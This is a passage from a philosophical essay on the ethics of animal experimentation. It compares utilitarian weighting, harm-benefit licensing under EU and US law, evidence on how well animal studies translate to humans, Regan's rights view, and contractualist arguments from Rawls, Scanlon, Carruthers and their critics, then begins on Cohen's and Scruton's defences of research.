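That leaves relationships, which seem to be what Brody has in mind. Sebo grants that relationships create special obligations but denies that they follow species boundaries, since people have close ties to some animals and none to most humans. He adds that a history of harming a group creates obligations to it, so researchers may owe laboratory animals more than they owe other animals. This is disputable, because the animals alive today are not the ones earlier researchers harmed. His better point is that partiality lets me help my children before yours, but does not let me injure yours to help mine. Brody needs a partiality that permits injury, and the ordinary examples of family and nation do not justify that.

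A defender of research might find a reason to give animals' interests less weight in an example by the philosopher Jean Kazez. Meredith (2022) uses it in *Is animal research ethical?*, on behalf of Understanding Animal Research, a British group that supports such research. A vegan is looking after ten children in a famine and owns a cow. Most people would say she should kill the cow to feed them but should not kill one child to feed the rest. Meredith suggests that kinship explains the difference. But a utilitarian who gives the cow's interests full weight can approve of killing it, because the deaths of ten children are a far greater loss. Killing one child to save nine is a harder case for a utilitarian, though Meredith notes that the survivors' distress would count against it. The example therefore doesn't show that the cow's interests should count for less.

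### Equal weight with unequal rights

People sometimes give an animal's interests more or less weight according to its mental complexity, rather than favouring their own species. DeGrazia and Millum consider a sliding scale, on which a monkey's pain counts for more than an equal pain in a turtle, and a two-level scheme, which gives persons full weight and all other sentient beings some lower weight. They ask why complexity should affect how much a pain matters. It can explain why one animal suffers more than another, but the comparison assumes that the two pains are equal.

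They also argue that neither scheme is stable. If complexity raises a monkey above a turtle, it should also raise a more complex person above a less complex one, and almost everyone rejects that. A defender of the two-level scheme can end the scale at persons, but then has to explain why complexity stops mattering there. Both schemes would also give less weight to the pain of a man whose severe cognitive disability prevents him from ever becoming a person in the relevant sense.

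DeGrazia and Millum prefer to set *w* at 1 for every sentient being and to give some beings rights as well. In their view, a right usually prevents others from sacrificing an individual's important interests for a greater total benefit. Beings with a *narrative identity*, who understand themselves as having a life that extends over time, have full rights because they make long-term plans, which a society that constantly traded off individuals' interests would threaten. Beings with less awareness of themselves over time have weaker rights, which a large enough benefit can override. Beings with no such awareness have no rights, but their interests still count equally.

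They assume, for the sake of argument, that mice and rats have too little of this awareness to have rights. The mouse version of C is then subject to the utilitarian sum, and it fails unless the numbers change. They think much rodent research fails too, because its harms, which include poor housing and isolation as well as the procedures, are nearly certain and its benefits are not. They would still allow some harmful research. Testing a vaccine on rodents might pass if the disease were deadly, rodents were a good model for it, and there were no better way to test the vaccine.

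DeGrazia and Millum regard great apes as borderline persons and would protect them roughly as the law protects young children. That rules out the experiment on the chimpanzee, whatever the benefit. The human C, whose capacities match the chimpanzee's, would have the same protection. Infants who are expected to become persons also have rights, because an injury now could frustrate the plans they will make later. In principle, other humans with less self-awareness than a chimpanzee would have weaker rights, or none if they had no awareness of themselves over time. But DeGrazia and Millum argue that the law should give rights to every living human after birth, because any other boundary would cause confusion and distress. They admit that this argument would fail in a society whose members were not distressed, and call the result a pill they have to swallow. Their argument has the same weakness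 as Singer's and Frey's appeal to side effects, though it affects fewer people.

### What licensing authorities weigh

European law has adopted part of the utilitarian method. Article 38 of EU Directive 2010/63 requires the authority that evaluates a project to carry out a harm-benefit analysis. The authority must judge whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering, pain and distress, taking ethical considerations into account, and whether the work may ultimately benefit humans, animals or the environment. The current wording of Britain's 1986 Act closely follows the Directive.

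Officials estimate the harm by placing each procedure in a severity class. *Animal Experiments in Research*, from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, lists depriving adult rats of food for 48 hours as moderate and isolating a social animal for a long time as severe. A separate class covers procedures under anaesthesia from which the animal never wakes. DRZE describes the criteria as vague and says experts disagree about how much distress particular procedures cause. The classes rank harms but don't measure them. Nothing in the Directive corresponds to *w*, so an official can decide that a cancer study justifies moderate harm to 200 mice without assigning a value to a mouse's pain.

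The Directive departs from utilitarianism by setting some limits that do not depend on the size of the benefit. Member states must normally forbid experiments on great apes and any procedure that causes severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. Both rules have exceptions. Experiments on apes may be allowed for the survival of the species or because of a life-threatening or debilitating disease in humans. A utilitarian might accept such limits as rules of thumb, because officials who can always appeal to a large enough benefit may persuade themselves too easily that they have found one.

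American law makes less use of this method. *The Muddled Middle* (Haynes, 1996) lists the basic criteria that review committees at American research institutions must apply. The experiment must have a good purpose and a sound design, and the remaining criteria amount to the 3Rs. None of them requires the committee to judge whether the purpose is worth the suffering that remains. For this reason, the notes on Brody describe the Animal Welfare Act as an example of lexical priority. In the test case, a committee that followed only these criteria could approve the experiment on the mouse, even though C loses more than A and B gain.

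The largest departure in both Europe and America is that nobody carries out such an analysis for human subjects. If C were a human being, the Mental Capacity Act would rule out the experiment however large *b* was, because C has nothing to gain from it and the harm is far from negligible. Haynes reports the philosopher Gary Varner's remark that researchers are rights theorists about humans and utilitarians about animals. This combination can be consistent, and DeGrazia and Millum defend a version of it based on self-awareness. Their argument cannot justify the law as it stands, because the law bases the distinction mainly on species.

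Harm-benefit analysis is also hard to reconcile with the view that only negotiators have moral standing. LaFollette and Shanks (1995) point out in *Util-izing Animals* that there would be no reason to weigh animals' suffering if animals had no moral worth. Anyone who weighs it accepts that in some possible case the animals' interests would outweigh the humans'. A contractarian could reply that officials weigh the suffering because voters dislike it, but the Directive requires them to consider the harm to the animals, not the voters' distress.

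### How often the benefit arrives

Defenders of animal research sometimes treat its benefits as beyond dispute. The philosopher Carl Cohen, in a passage that Bass quotes, calls them "incalculably great" and concludes that on utilitarian grounds it would be wrong *not* to use animals. Bass replies that a list of medical successes doesn't weigh benefits against harms, because it leaves out the animals' suffering and the harm that misleading results do to people. A treatment that works in animals may be useless or dangerous in people, and one that would have helped people may never reach them because it failed in animals. The latter loss is especially hard to estimate because nobody tests the rejected treatment in patients.

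Bass also argues that research should get credit only for benefits that people would not otherwise have had. If scientists would have made the same discovery a year later without animals, the animal experiment only brought it forward by a year. The money might also have done more good elsewhere, for instance by helping children in poor countries. A consistent utilitarian has to make this last comparison, but a licensing authority does not. The standard is demanding, and most medical research that uses no animals would fail it too.

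In a 2024 study in *PLOS Biology*, Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues measured how often treatments progress from animals to people. They pooled 122 earlier reviews, covering 54 human diseases and 367 treatments. Half of the treatments went on to a study in humans, and 40% to a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or a comparison group. Only 5% received regulatory approval. The median time from animal studies to approval was ten years. Yet for treatments tested in both animals and humans, positive results in the two agreed 86% of the time.

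If we took 5% as the value of *p* in the test case, *b* would have to exceed 80 for the experiment to pass at full weight. But 5% is not the probability that an animal experiment does some good. A treatment may not be approved because a company runs out of money or because too little time has passed, and an experiment that reveals a dangerous side effect is useful because it stops the treatment from going further. One approved drug may also help millions of people, which could take *b* far above 80. The 86% figure doesn't settle the question either, because the treatments that researchers choose to test in patients are unlikely to be a fair sample of those that worked in animals.

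Animal experiments predict the effects of some treatments in humans better than others. DeGrazia and Millum cite a 2007 comparison by Pablo Perel and colleagues of six treatments tested in both animals and humans. The results broadly agreed for three treatments and not for the other three. The drug tirilazad, for example, improved stroke outcomes in animals but worsened them in patients. DRZE reports that the German Research Foundation, which funds animal research, estimates that animal experiments predict roughly 70% of undesirable effects in humans. These figures cannot settle whether animal research as a whole passes the utilitarian test, but they show that the possibility of a cure is not enough to justify a particular experiment. They also suggest that a licensing authority should look for evidence of how well the proposed animal model has predicted human results in the past.

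### Plans to replace animals

Governments have begun to support methods that do not need animals, which also affects the comparison of harms and benefits. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to phase out its requirement for animal tests of monoclonal antibodies (a large class of drugs made from immune proteins) and some other drugs. It proposed to rely more on computer models, human cells and miniature organs grown in the laboratory, and safety data from people who had taken a drug in other countries. It aimed, within three to five years, to make animal studies the exception in safety testing before human trials. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let developers of some antibodies shorten or omit six-month toxicity studies in monkeys.

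The British government published its own strategy in November 2025. It aims to end regulatory tests on animals for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin sensitisation by the end of 2026, and to end the use of mice to test the strength of botulinum toxin in 2027. It also aims to reduce the use of dogs and monkeys by 2030 in studies of how a drug moves through the body. The strategy came too late to explain the record low number of animal procedures in Britain in 2025.

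Both plans mostly concern tests that regulators require, where a laboratory knows what it needs to measure and can check a new method against old results. They are less useful to a scientist studying how an unfamiliar disease develops in a living body. Such work is basic research, which makes up a large part of animal use (55% in Germany in 2022, according to DRZE).

Replacement can also settle a case without agreement on the value of *w*. If a cell-culture study would give A and B the full 3, the experiment on C adds nothing, and even someone who discounted C's loss by 98% would have no reason to prefer it. Brody, Singer and a licensing official could therefore all support the two plans while disagreeing about almost everything else. If the replacement is slower or less reliable, however, they will again disagree about how much suffering the information from the experiment justifies.

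### Regan's objection to adding up

The American philosopher Tom Regan thought the whole method was wrong, even when it gives the right answer. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that any being with an experienced life that can go well or badly for it is a "subject-of-a-life" and has inherent value. He complained that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, caring only about the pleasure or pain each contains. If A and B gained 5 from the experiment instead of 3, a utilitarian would approve of it and hold that the sum had already taken any complaint of C's into account. Regan replies that C has a right not to be harmed merely because others would benefit, so he would forbid the experiment for any value of *b*.

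It is less clear that this covers the mouse. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), a later essay on the book's argument, Regan uses "animal" to mean a mentally normal mammal of a year or more, unless he indicates otherwise. Laboratories often use mice at two or three months old. But Regan did not intend the definition as a boundary. He came to think that birds very probably qualify and that fish may, and it would be strange to exclude a young mouse because of a definition adopted for convenience.

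Utilitarians can reply that the people who would benefit from research are also separate individuals, with lives that can go well or badly, and that a rule protecting C leaves some of them ill. Meredith makes the strong claim that stopping animal research transfers suffering from animals now to humans in the future. Regan can answer that experimenting on C violates its rights, while failing to find a cure does not violate a patient's rights. The patient has no more claim to a cure obtained by harming C than to an organ taken from an unwilling donor. This answer depends on a moral difference between harming someone and failing to help them, which utilitarians reject and most other people accept.

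Regan's treatment of emergencies makes his position harder to defend. He imagines a lifeboat carrying several humans and a dog, all of whom will die unless one goes overboard. He says it should be the dog, because the dog would lose less by dying than any of the humans would, and he would say the same if there were a million dogs. Haynes reports that Varner thinks this reasoning should also lead Regan to allow experiments in which sacrificing animals would save human lives. Regan replies that the dog is already in danger, whereas a researcher puts a healthy animal at risk without its consent. Varner answers that governments impose risks on people without their consent when they go to war or change economic policy.

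Varner's examples are not quite parallel to animal experiments. Economic policy exposes many people to a small risk, and usually some chance of benefit, whereas an experimenter selects a particular animal for nearly certain harm and gives it nothing in return. Wartime conscription is a closer parallel, and many people think it is sometimes justified. But few of them would say the same about conscripting people for medical experiments, so the example gives little support to experiments on C.

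DeGrazia and Millum have a different objection to giving every sentient being rights. Most people think it is permissible to kill rats that probably carry disease if they invade a house where children live and nothing else will remove them. A strong right against being sacrificed for the benefit of others would seem to forbid this. Regan could reply that the rats are a threat, even if an innocent one, and that the parents are defending their children. A laboratory mouse threatens nobody until a scientist infects it, so permission to kill the rats does not extend to the mouse.

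Regan's view protects the human C without depending on anyone's outrage, fear or affection, which neither Singer nor Frey can do. It does so by giving the same protection to the chimpanzee, and very likely to the mouse. Even if the experiment on C would yield a benefit of 4,000 instead of 3, Regan would refuse to perform it on any of the three. A utilitarian would ask only whether there was another way to get the 4,000, and whether the side effects of using the human would outweigh that benefit.

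## Rules that rational agents would agree to: Rawls (1971) to Carruthers (1992)

Regan gave C a right that does not depend on anyone's agreement. Contractualists also want to stop people from sacrificing one individual for a larger total benefit, but they derive rights from an agreement, and C cannot agree to anything. Unlike Gauthier, they do not let the parties exploit their bargaining strength, so they need a reason other than C's weakness to leave C out.

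### Rawls's original position

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known contractualist theory. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles free and rational people would accept if they wanted to further their own interests and began as equals. In this imaginary situation, which he calls the *original position*, they know the general facts of psychology and economics, but a veil of ignorance hides each person's own class, talents, strength and idea of a good life. Someone cutting a cake without knowing which slice he will get has a reason to cut it evenly, and someone choosing rules behind the veil has a similar reason not to favour the rich or the clever. Nobody has to believe that such people could exist, because anyone can reason as they would by setting aside what they know about themselves.

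Rawls was writing about justice, by which he meant how a society's main institutions distribute rights, duties and benefits. Early in the book he says that the contract idea seems to leave out our conduct towards animals. He thinks questions about that conduct are very important, but does not claim that the contract idea can settle them. Baldwin (2023), in *Rawls and Animal Moral Personality*, notes that Rawls thought it wrong to be cruel to animals or to destroy a whole species, but did not think animals were entitled to justice. Philosophers still disagree about whether they are. Attfield and Humphreys (2025), in *Nonhuman Animals and the Scope of Justice*, report much wider agreement that we have obligations towards animals than that these are obligations of justice. The difference has practical consequences in Rawls's theory, because he does not let a society give up justice for greater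 welfare.

Rawls leaves animals out because they are not *moral persons*. A moral person can form an idea of their own good, expressed in a plan of life, and has a sense of justice. Anyone who has these two powers to a minimum degree counts as a moral person, and having more of them brings no extra claim, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it. Rowlands (2009) points out in *Animal Rights* that Rawls is cautious here. Rawls says that moral personality is enough for equal justice but leaves open whether it is necessary, and he qualifies his exclusion of animals with "presumably" or "or so it is generally believed". He counts infants as moral persons because they will normally develop the two powers, but he admits that people who permanently lack them are a difficulty and does not try to resolve it. He therefore gives no definite answer about the human version of C.

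### The test case behind the veil

Suppose the parties have to choose between a rule that forbids the experiment on C and a rule that allows it, and that A and B would share the extra 3 equally.

| | Experiment forbidden | Experiment allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Average, if one might be A, B or C | 4⅔ | 4⅓ | −⅓ |
| Worst position, if one might be A, B or C | 4 | 0 | −4 |
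| Average, if one might be only A or B | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |

Someone with an equal chance of being A, B or C should expect to lose ⅓ from the experiment, since (1.5 + 1.5 − 4) / 3 = −⅓. Rawls did not want the parties to gamble on an average, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. The experiment lowers that position from 4 to 0, so they would forbid it on either method. If they know that they will be A or B, they would allow it on either method, because each gains 1.5. The verdict therefore depends on who is behind the veil, and the parties' reasoning about risk cannot settle who should be there.

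When C is included, the two methods can disagree if the benefits are larger. If the experiment raised the welfare of A and B by 3 each, the average would rise from 4⅔ to 5⅓, and someone who cared only about the average would accept it. A Rawlsian party would still refuse. This rule comes close to giving the protection that Regan wanted, but it protects whoever is worst off, who may be a patient. Suppose an illness had left B with a welfare of 1, and an experiment that lowered C from 4 to 2 would raise B to 5. The lowest welfare would rise from 1 to 2, so the parties would choose the experiment.

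### Scanlon's test and the trustee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* notes that the word often refers more narrowly to the theory of the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon. His theory has no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are, but they all want to find rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A person cannot reject a rule merely because it is inconvenient. According to the advocacy group Animal Ethics, I can reject a rule because of the burden it puts on me, unless every alternative would put a greater burden on someone else.

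A and B would each lose 1.5 if the experiment were banned, and C would lose 4 if it were permitted. If anyone may object on C's behalf, the objection succeeds. It would succeed even if the experiment gave 1.5 to each of a thousand people, because Scanlon compares individual complaints one against another and does not add them together. A utilitarian would weigh a total benefit of 1,500 against C's loss of 4. But a single patient who would lose 10 without the research would have a stronger complaint than C. Allowing objections on C's behalf under Scanlon's test would therefore rule out many experiments with small, widely shared benefits but might still allow some that would save a life.

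If nobody can object on C's behalf, A can reject the ban. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon considers giving such beings a *trustee*, who asks what they could reasonably reject if they could understand the question. He thinks this is the right way to include humans who cannot reason for themselves, and that their being born to humans is a strong reason to include them. He leaves the option open for animals but does not adopt it. In *Contractualism and our duties to nonhuman animals* (2006), Talbert points out that Scanlon's theory covers only the part of morality concerned with what we owe to each other. An animal's pain might therefore give us a moral reason to act even if we do not owe it to the animal to do so.

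Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, thinks this leaves out too many beings and that trustees are not the best remedy. He argues that we owe duties to animals because they can have relationships with us, as people discover with their pets. On this view, a beagle bred for a laboratory has the same claim as one that lives with a family, because both can form such relationships. It is less clear that a mouse can. A trustee could speak for any animal that can suffer, but a contractualist still has to explain why an animal should have a trustee.

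### Carruthers: humans in, animals out

Peter Carruthers thinks there is no good reason to give animals a trustee. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), and in a later essay with the same title, he argues that contractualism gives moral standing to all humans and to no animals. In the essay, he assumes that most animals have beliefs and desires and that many consciously feel pain and fear, but that animals are not rational agents. A *rational agent*, in his sense, can govern its conduct by general rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and can consider what would follow if a community adopted them. Negotiating requires less, because a being might keep a simple bargain without considering what would happen if everyone followed the same rule.

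He thinks that even chimpanzees and gorillas fail this test, though he admits that this is more controversial than it is for other animals. If a species on Mars or on Earth turned out to pass, its members would have full standing. His argument has the following steps:

1. Moral rules are those that rational agents would agree to behind a veil of ignorance (Rawls), or that none of them could reasonably reject (Scanlon).
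2. These agents may not rely on moral beliefs, because the agreement is supposed to determine which moral beliefs are true.
3. Every rational agent has standing, because each would insist on it.
4. Rational agents also have reason to give standing to all other humans.
5. They have no comparable reason to give it to animals.
6. So all humans have moral standing, and no animals do.

The fourth step is the hardest for him, because a human who is not a rational agent seems to be in the same position as a mouse. His main argument for it is about social stability. People love their children and their ageing relatives as much as they love anything, whether or not those relatives can reason. If the state could use infants in painful experiments and compensate the parents, families would resist violently. Rational agents would foresee this and choose rules that people could bring themselves to obey.

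In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of the 1992 book, Carruthers argues that a child needs a right of its own because a rule against upsetting the parents would not be enough. Suppose your Mercedes is blocking the entrance to a mine in which I am trapped, and I face a five-day wait although my life is not in danger. I may destroy the car, however fond of it you are, but no parent could accept the destruction of a child on the same grounds.

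Carruthers also gives a slippery slope argument. No sharp line divides babies from adults, or people who reason poorly from people who cannot reason at all. A philosopher could grade rights by rationality, but such a rule would encourage most people to look for further groups to exclude. The boundary between humans and animals is easy to see, so he thinks it is much safer to draw the line there. The Nazi killing of disabled people, which began before the extermination camps and supplied some of their staff and methods, gives this worry some historical support. It does not prove that every such distinction leads to atrocity, since the regime already hated many of its later victims.

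Carruthers considers two more direct arguments for including all humans and rejects both. The first is that Rawls sometimes treats the parties as heads of family lines, who would protect their descendants. Carruthers replies that in Scanlon's version real people know whether they will have children, and those who will not could reject the rule. The second is that anyone might become senile or suffer a brain injury. He answers that many people do not want the same protections in that condition and would prefer a quick death, and that they might no longer be the same person. But someone who hopes to be killed quickly if they become senile has not agreed to painful experiments. The second argument may therefore be stronger than he allows, although it does not directly cover C, whose impairments are lifelong.

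Some societies have let infants or old people die and still remained stable, which seems to count against the stability argument. Carruthers replies that traditional or religious beliefs sustained these practices, and that modern societies cannot rely on beliefs nobody may question. Many of these societies were also close to starvation, and they usually withdrew help from people they could not support. That is a good reason to distinguish them from a rich society that experiments on a healthy infant.

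If people's attachments can give infants standing, attachment to pets might do the same for dogs. Carruthers thinks pet-keeping may be a local custom, whereas love for one's children is part of human nature. Attachment to pets is also usually weaker, since most people would give up a cat that caused a child severe allergic reactions. He does not count violence by groups such as the Animal Liberation Front as evidence of instability, because it comes from moral beliefs, which his second step excludes. Even if attachment did give pets standing, it would not give standing to laboratory mice.

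In the test case, the theory allows the experiment on the mouse and the chimpanzee but forbids it on the human being. This is close to what defenders of present practice want, although it does not directly support Britain's ban on experiments on great apes. Carruthers insists that the human, C, would not have second-class standing, because the agents grant the same basic rights to everyone, even though their reasons for granting them to C are indirect.

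### Hiding the parties' species

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan argued that Rawls had excluded animals by his choice of which facts to hide from the parties. Regan saw no good reason to tell the parties their species if they do not know their sex, class or talents. Donald VanDeVeer had made a similar proposal in 1979. A party who might turn out to be a chimpanzee would want rules that protected chimpanzees, and in the test case would forbid the experiment.

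Carruthers answers that Rawls designed the veil to hide features that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race and sex. He guesses that a clear majority think species is relevant. But he also says most people think torturing a cat is wrong because of what happens to the cat, and he treats that belief as one to explain away. If he uses common beliefs to settle what the veil hides, he needs a reason to rely on the belief about species and discount the one about the cat.

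His better reply is that species ignorance makes no sense in Scanlon's version, where people know everything about themselves. He adds that Scanlon can explain why sex is irrelevant, whereas Rawls has to assume it. Women would veto a rule that favoured men, and men would veto one that favoured women. Animals cannot veto a rule that favours humans, but some people would veto a rule that favours animals because they would lose by it. This reply succeeds against species ignorance in Scanlon's version, but a trustee for the chimpanzee could veto a rule that favours humans.

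Carruthers therefore has to reject trustees as well. He argues that nobody would appoint one for animals without already believing that animals deserve protection, and the parties may not rely on moral beliefs. He also thinks that representatives of animals would have no reason to accept anything less than equal rights, which he finds too extreme. People could then, he adds, demand representatives for mountains and ancient buildings. In his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals*, he concedes that buildings have no interests but replies that things can go well or badly for trees, at least.

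Rowlands answers this by imagining that God lets him choose moral rules before deciding what he will become in his next life. If he might become a rock, he would not ask for protection, because nothing would matter to him as a rock. The same is true of a tree if it feels nothing. If he might become an animal that can suffer, he has something to fear. The parties should therefore choose on behalf of every being they could rationally worry about becoming, which includes animals that can suffer but not plants or buildings.

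Rowlands's story about choosing a future life is more convincing than his main argument, which is that rationality is as unearned as inherited wealth. Rawls objected to letting people profit from advantages they did not deserve, including natural talents. Rowlands points out that nobody earns the capacity to reason or membership of the human species either, and concludes that the veil of ignorance must hide both. Rawls could reply that his objection concerns how members of a society should share its benefits, and does not settle who the members are. Unearned features can also be relevant to how we treat someone. Nobody earns the ability to feel pain, but it is fair to give painkillers only to those who can feel it. Rowlands also needs to show that the ability to reason has no bearing on whether an injury hurts, and his story does this without mentioning desert.

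Rowlands blames Rawls's reluctance to include animals on ideas left over from mutual-advantage theories. One is that the parties must be roughly equal in power. This assumption is unnecessary behind the veil of ignorance, since a single person could do all the reasoning there. Another is that only those able to help make a contract can benefit from it.

Carruthers has a deeper reason for keeping that connection. He thinks that people constructed morality to make cooperative life possible, and that evolution gave us an innate wish to justify our conduct to others who can accept or reject the justification. He argues that if we extended the contract to animals, we would no longer understand where moral ideas come from or why we should care about them. Rowlands calls this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a thing's origin fixes what it is now. Even if morality began as a way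 for genes to spread through cooperation among social animals, it would not follow that only genes matter. Carruthers denies making this mistake, since he does not claim that moral statements are about survival. But many people now want to justify what they do to animals, and he has not shown that this wish makes no sense.

Norcross (2000), in *Three Approaches to the Ethical Status of Animals*, argues that all the well-known contract theories assume their conclusion about animals. He asks who "everyone" includes in the claim that morality is based on reciprocity because reciprocity benefits everyone. If it includes every being that can suffer, animals' inability to return a favour may affect how we should help them, but it does not make their interests count for less. If it includes only humans, the argument has excluded animals from the start.

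The charge is fair against anyone who uses contractualism to prove to a doubter that animals do not count. In his essay, Carruthers openly assumes that some form of contractualism is correct and asks what follows. He can defend that assumption by showing that the theory explains other moral beliefs well. But then its implications for animals also count as evidence for or against it, and a reader who finds them hard to believe has some reason to reject the theory.

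### A human being whom nobody loves

The stability argument depends on people loving their relatives. Norcross therefore imagines a new birth defect that causes severe cognitive impairment, turns the skin green and prevents any emotional bond between parent and child. These children are no more impaired than other people who have standing, but nobody would fight for them, and their skin would distinguish them so clearly that excluding them would not put anyone else at risk. He says a theory that attaches moral importance to such differences "doesn't deserve to be taken seriously".

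Carruthers has arguments he could use in reply. In *Contractualism and Character*, a later chapter of the 1992 book, he argues that we naturally sympathise with anyone who has human form and behaves in human ways. A green child would still cry like any other, and people who taught themselves to ignore the crying might find it easier to ignore the suffering of others. The parties are also choosing rules for a whole society, and a simple rule that protects every human being is easier to keep than one with exceptions.

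This reply protects the human C better than it protects Norcross's green children, because C looks like everyone else. But suppose the rule allowed an experiment only after a court had confirmed that the subject was permanently unable to reason and had no relatives or friends. Families would have little to fear, and A and B would gain 1.5 each. Carruthers would have to show that even this narrow exception would be abused or would weaken people's sympathy enough to outweigh the benefits. Norcross doubts it, noting that we already deny some people with severe impairments a vote or a place at college without endangering anyone else's. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because those people have no interest in voting or going to college, whereas C has an interest in not being harmed.

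Neither has much evidence about what such a rule would do. But Carruthers can say that once the parties have given C a right, anyone who experiments on C wrongs C, whatever the parties' reasons for giving it. This improves on Singer's and Frey's appeal to side effects, which gave C no right. However, if people could live stably with the exception, Carruthers would have no reason to give C the right.

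### Astrid and her cat

Carruthers does not want to say that people may do anything they like to animals. He tests possible explanations of why some treatment is wrong by imagining an astronaut, Astrid, who has left Earth for good in a rocket with no means of communication. She has a cat and the *Mona Lisa* on board, and when she gets bored she uses the painting as a dartboard in one version of the story and the cat in another. Carruthers is willing to say that she does nothing wrong by throwing darts at a painting no one else will ever see, but he thinks it is clearly wrong to throw them at the cat. The feelings of animal lovers cannot explain the difference, since no animal lover will ever find out.

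Carruthers argues that Astrid's act is cruel, and that we can condemn an act for the character it reveals even if it violates nobody's rights. He compares her to a doctor who sees a man collapse in a hotel bar and goes on drinking. The bar is full of other doctors, so the man comes to no extra harm, but the doctor's indifference is still a fault. Rational agents would want everyone to develop sympathy for other people, because everyone needs help at some time. In a culture like ours, where people treat pets as family and teach children kindness by telling them not to hurt the cat, someone who enjoys hurting a cat probably lacks that sympathy.

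Astrid will never meet another human being, so her cruelty cannot endanger one. Carruthers replies that she has still failed to do her share to develop the character everyone has reason to want. He adds that a kind person who frees a trapped dog acts for the dog's sake, not to improve herself, although the reason we should be kind has to do with humans.

Norcross objects that this is not why we condemn cruelty to animals. If we learned that Mother Teresa had tortured cats for fun, we would be dismayed because we think it is wrong to treat cats that way. We would not conclude that she had been a danger to people or that torturing cats was sometimes harmless. Carruthers's account also makes the wrongness depend on local custom. He accepts that where people do not keep pets, someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of the meat may not be cruel. The dog suffers just as much there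 as it would here, and many people will think its suffering is what matters.

### What indirect duties imply for experiments

These duties place few limits on laboratories. In *Contractualism and Character*, Carruthers says that almost any serious and legitimate motive is enough to keep an act from showing a cruel character. A technician who tests detergents on animals is earning a living and may be as kind at home as anyone else. He thinks people can become hardened to animal suffering at work without becoming hardened to human suffering. By this standard, experimenting on the mouse C is not wrong, whether the aim is to develop a medicine or a detergent.

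He also considers whether society should reorganise such work out of respect for people who hate the thought of it. At first he compares them to people upset by others' private sexual practices, and suggests telling them not to think about it. Later he withdraws the comparison because sympathy for animals, unlike prudishness, reveals a good character. But he still rejects their demands, arguing that concern for animals distracts people from human hunger and other more important problems, and he hopes to reverse the growth of that concern.

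In *Contractarianism Gone Wild* (1994), David Boonin-Vail argues that Carruthers's premises lead much further than this, because a party behind the veil does not know whether they will be someone who cannot stop thinking about suffering animals. Such a person may be very distressed, while others gain only a slightly better meal or a new shampoo. The party would therefore forbid making animals suffer for such gains, even in private. The same reasoning would not forbid private homosexual sex, because people who had to give it up would lose far more than disapproving neighbours would gain.

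Boonin-Vail also rejects the defence based on the workers' motives. Workers need jobs, but not ones that hurt animals, and rational agents could choose an economy with other jobs. Carruthers also does not consider the motives of the customers, who pay for the suffering in return for a trivial benefit. Boonin-Vail's main example is factory farming, but he thinks the same standard applies to product testing. By that standard, the detergent test would be wrong but much medical research would not, because a treatment for a serious disease is not a trivial benefit.

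Boonin-Vail's other objection threatens the distinction between humans and animals. Carruthers says that humans who cannot reason have standing because rational agents benefit if everyone treats those humans as mattering for their own sake. He also says that rational agents benefit if people are kind to animals for the animals' sake. If the first benefit is enough to create standing, Boonin-Vail argues, the second should be too. Carruthers calls the belief that animals have standing an illusion that comes from confusing a kind person's attitude with the theory that justifies it. But one could say the same of the belief that infants have standing.

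Robinson, in *Commentary*, a response to Boonin-Vail, suggests that a contractualist can distinguish the two cases by separating a principle's content from its kind of justification. The parties might adopt one principle that gives every human a right not to be used in harmful experiments and another that requires people to be kind to animals. The right would protect the human C even if A and B stood to gain a great deal, while kindness to the mouse could give way to a medical purpose. C would then have more protection than the mouse, but the reason would still be that this suits rational agents, and C could lose the right if what suits them changed.

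## Why all humans might be members: Cohen (1986) to the present

Most defenders of animal research want the human C to have rights that do not depend on what suits other people. They need a reason to include every human being, even those who cannot negotiate or reason. They usually propose that rights belong to kinds of being. On this view, C has rights because C is human, and humans are the kind of being that can make moral judgements.

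### Cohen and the argument from kinds

The American philosopher Carl Cohen made this proposal famous in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986). He defines a right as a claim, or potential claim, that one party can make against another, and says that such claims make sense only in a community of moral agents. To have a right, a being must be able to understand rules of duty that apply to everyone, itself included, and to see that justice may conflict with its own interest. Monkeys have families and wolves live in groups, but Cohen thinks that neither can apply a moral rule to a particular case and conclude that an act is wrong. He concludes that animals have no rights, and so experiments on them cannot violate their rights.

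Cohen argues that people still have obligations to animals, because some obligations do not come from rights. His dog has no right to daily exercise, for example, but he is obliged to provide it. He says we should treat animals humanely, but that a rodent's pain does not count as much as a human being's, and he calls himself a speciesist. He also argues that researchers should use more animals, because animals could bear some of the risks that human subjects now take. This conflicts with reduction, one of the 3Rs.

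Cohen acknowledges that some humans cannot make moral judgements either, but he replies that this capacity is "not a test to be administered to human beings one by one". He argues that humans are of a kind that scientists may experiment on only with voluntary consent, whereas animals are of a kind that can neither give nor withhold consent. He adds that disabled people retain something that animals have never had.

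It is hard to say what the human C retains, since C has never been able to make moral judgements and never will be. In *Justice at the Margins*, Bauer and Svolba quote a 2001 version of Cohen's argument, in which he says that human lives will be, have been or remain essentially moral. That covers a baby and a person with dementia, but not C. Consent does not separate C from the mouse either, since neither can give it. Cohen treats this inability as a barrier to using C but not the mouse, so his distinction between them depends entirely on the kind of being C is.

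### Scruton's community of negotiators

The English philosopher Roger Scruton came closer than Cohen to the idea that ethics settles conflicts of interest among humans. He set out his view in 1996 in a pamphlet and two newspaper articles. The first article, *Talk on the wild side* (Scruton, 1996), describes moral judgement as a device for living by agreement, which lets people resolve conflicts by negotiation instead of force or fraud.

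The pamphlet explains what negotiation requires. People depend on one another but also want to be free, so they come into conflict and have to find a peaceful way out of it. According to Scruton, in *Animal rights and wrongs*, each party to a negotiation must:

- be able to give reasons and tell good ones from bad;
- be free to choose, and take responsibility for the outcome;
- want the other's consent, and make concessions to get it;
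- treat the other's life, safety and freedom as inviolable;
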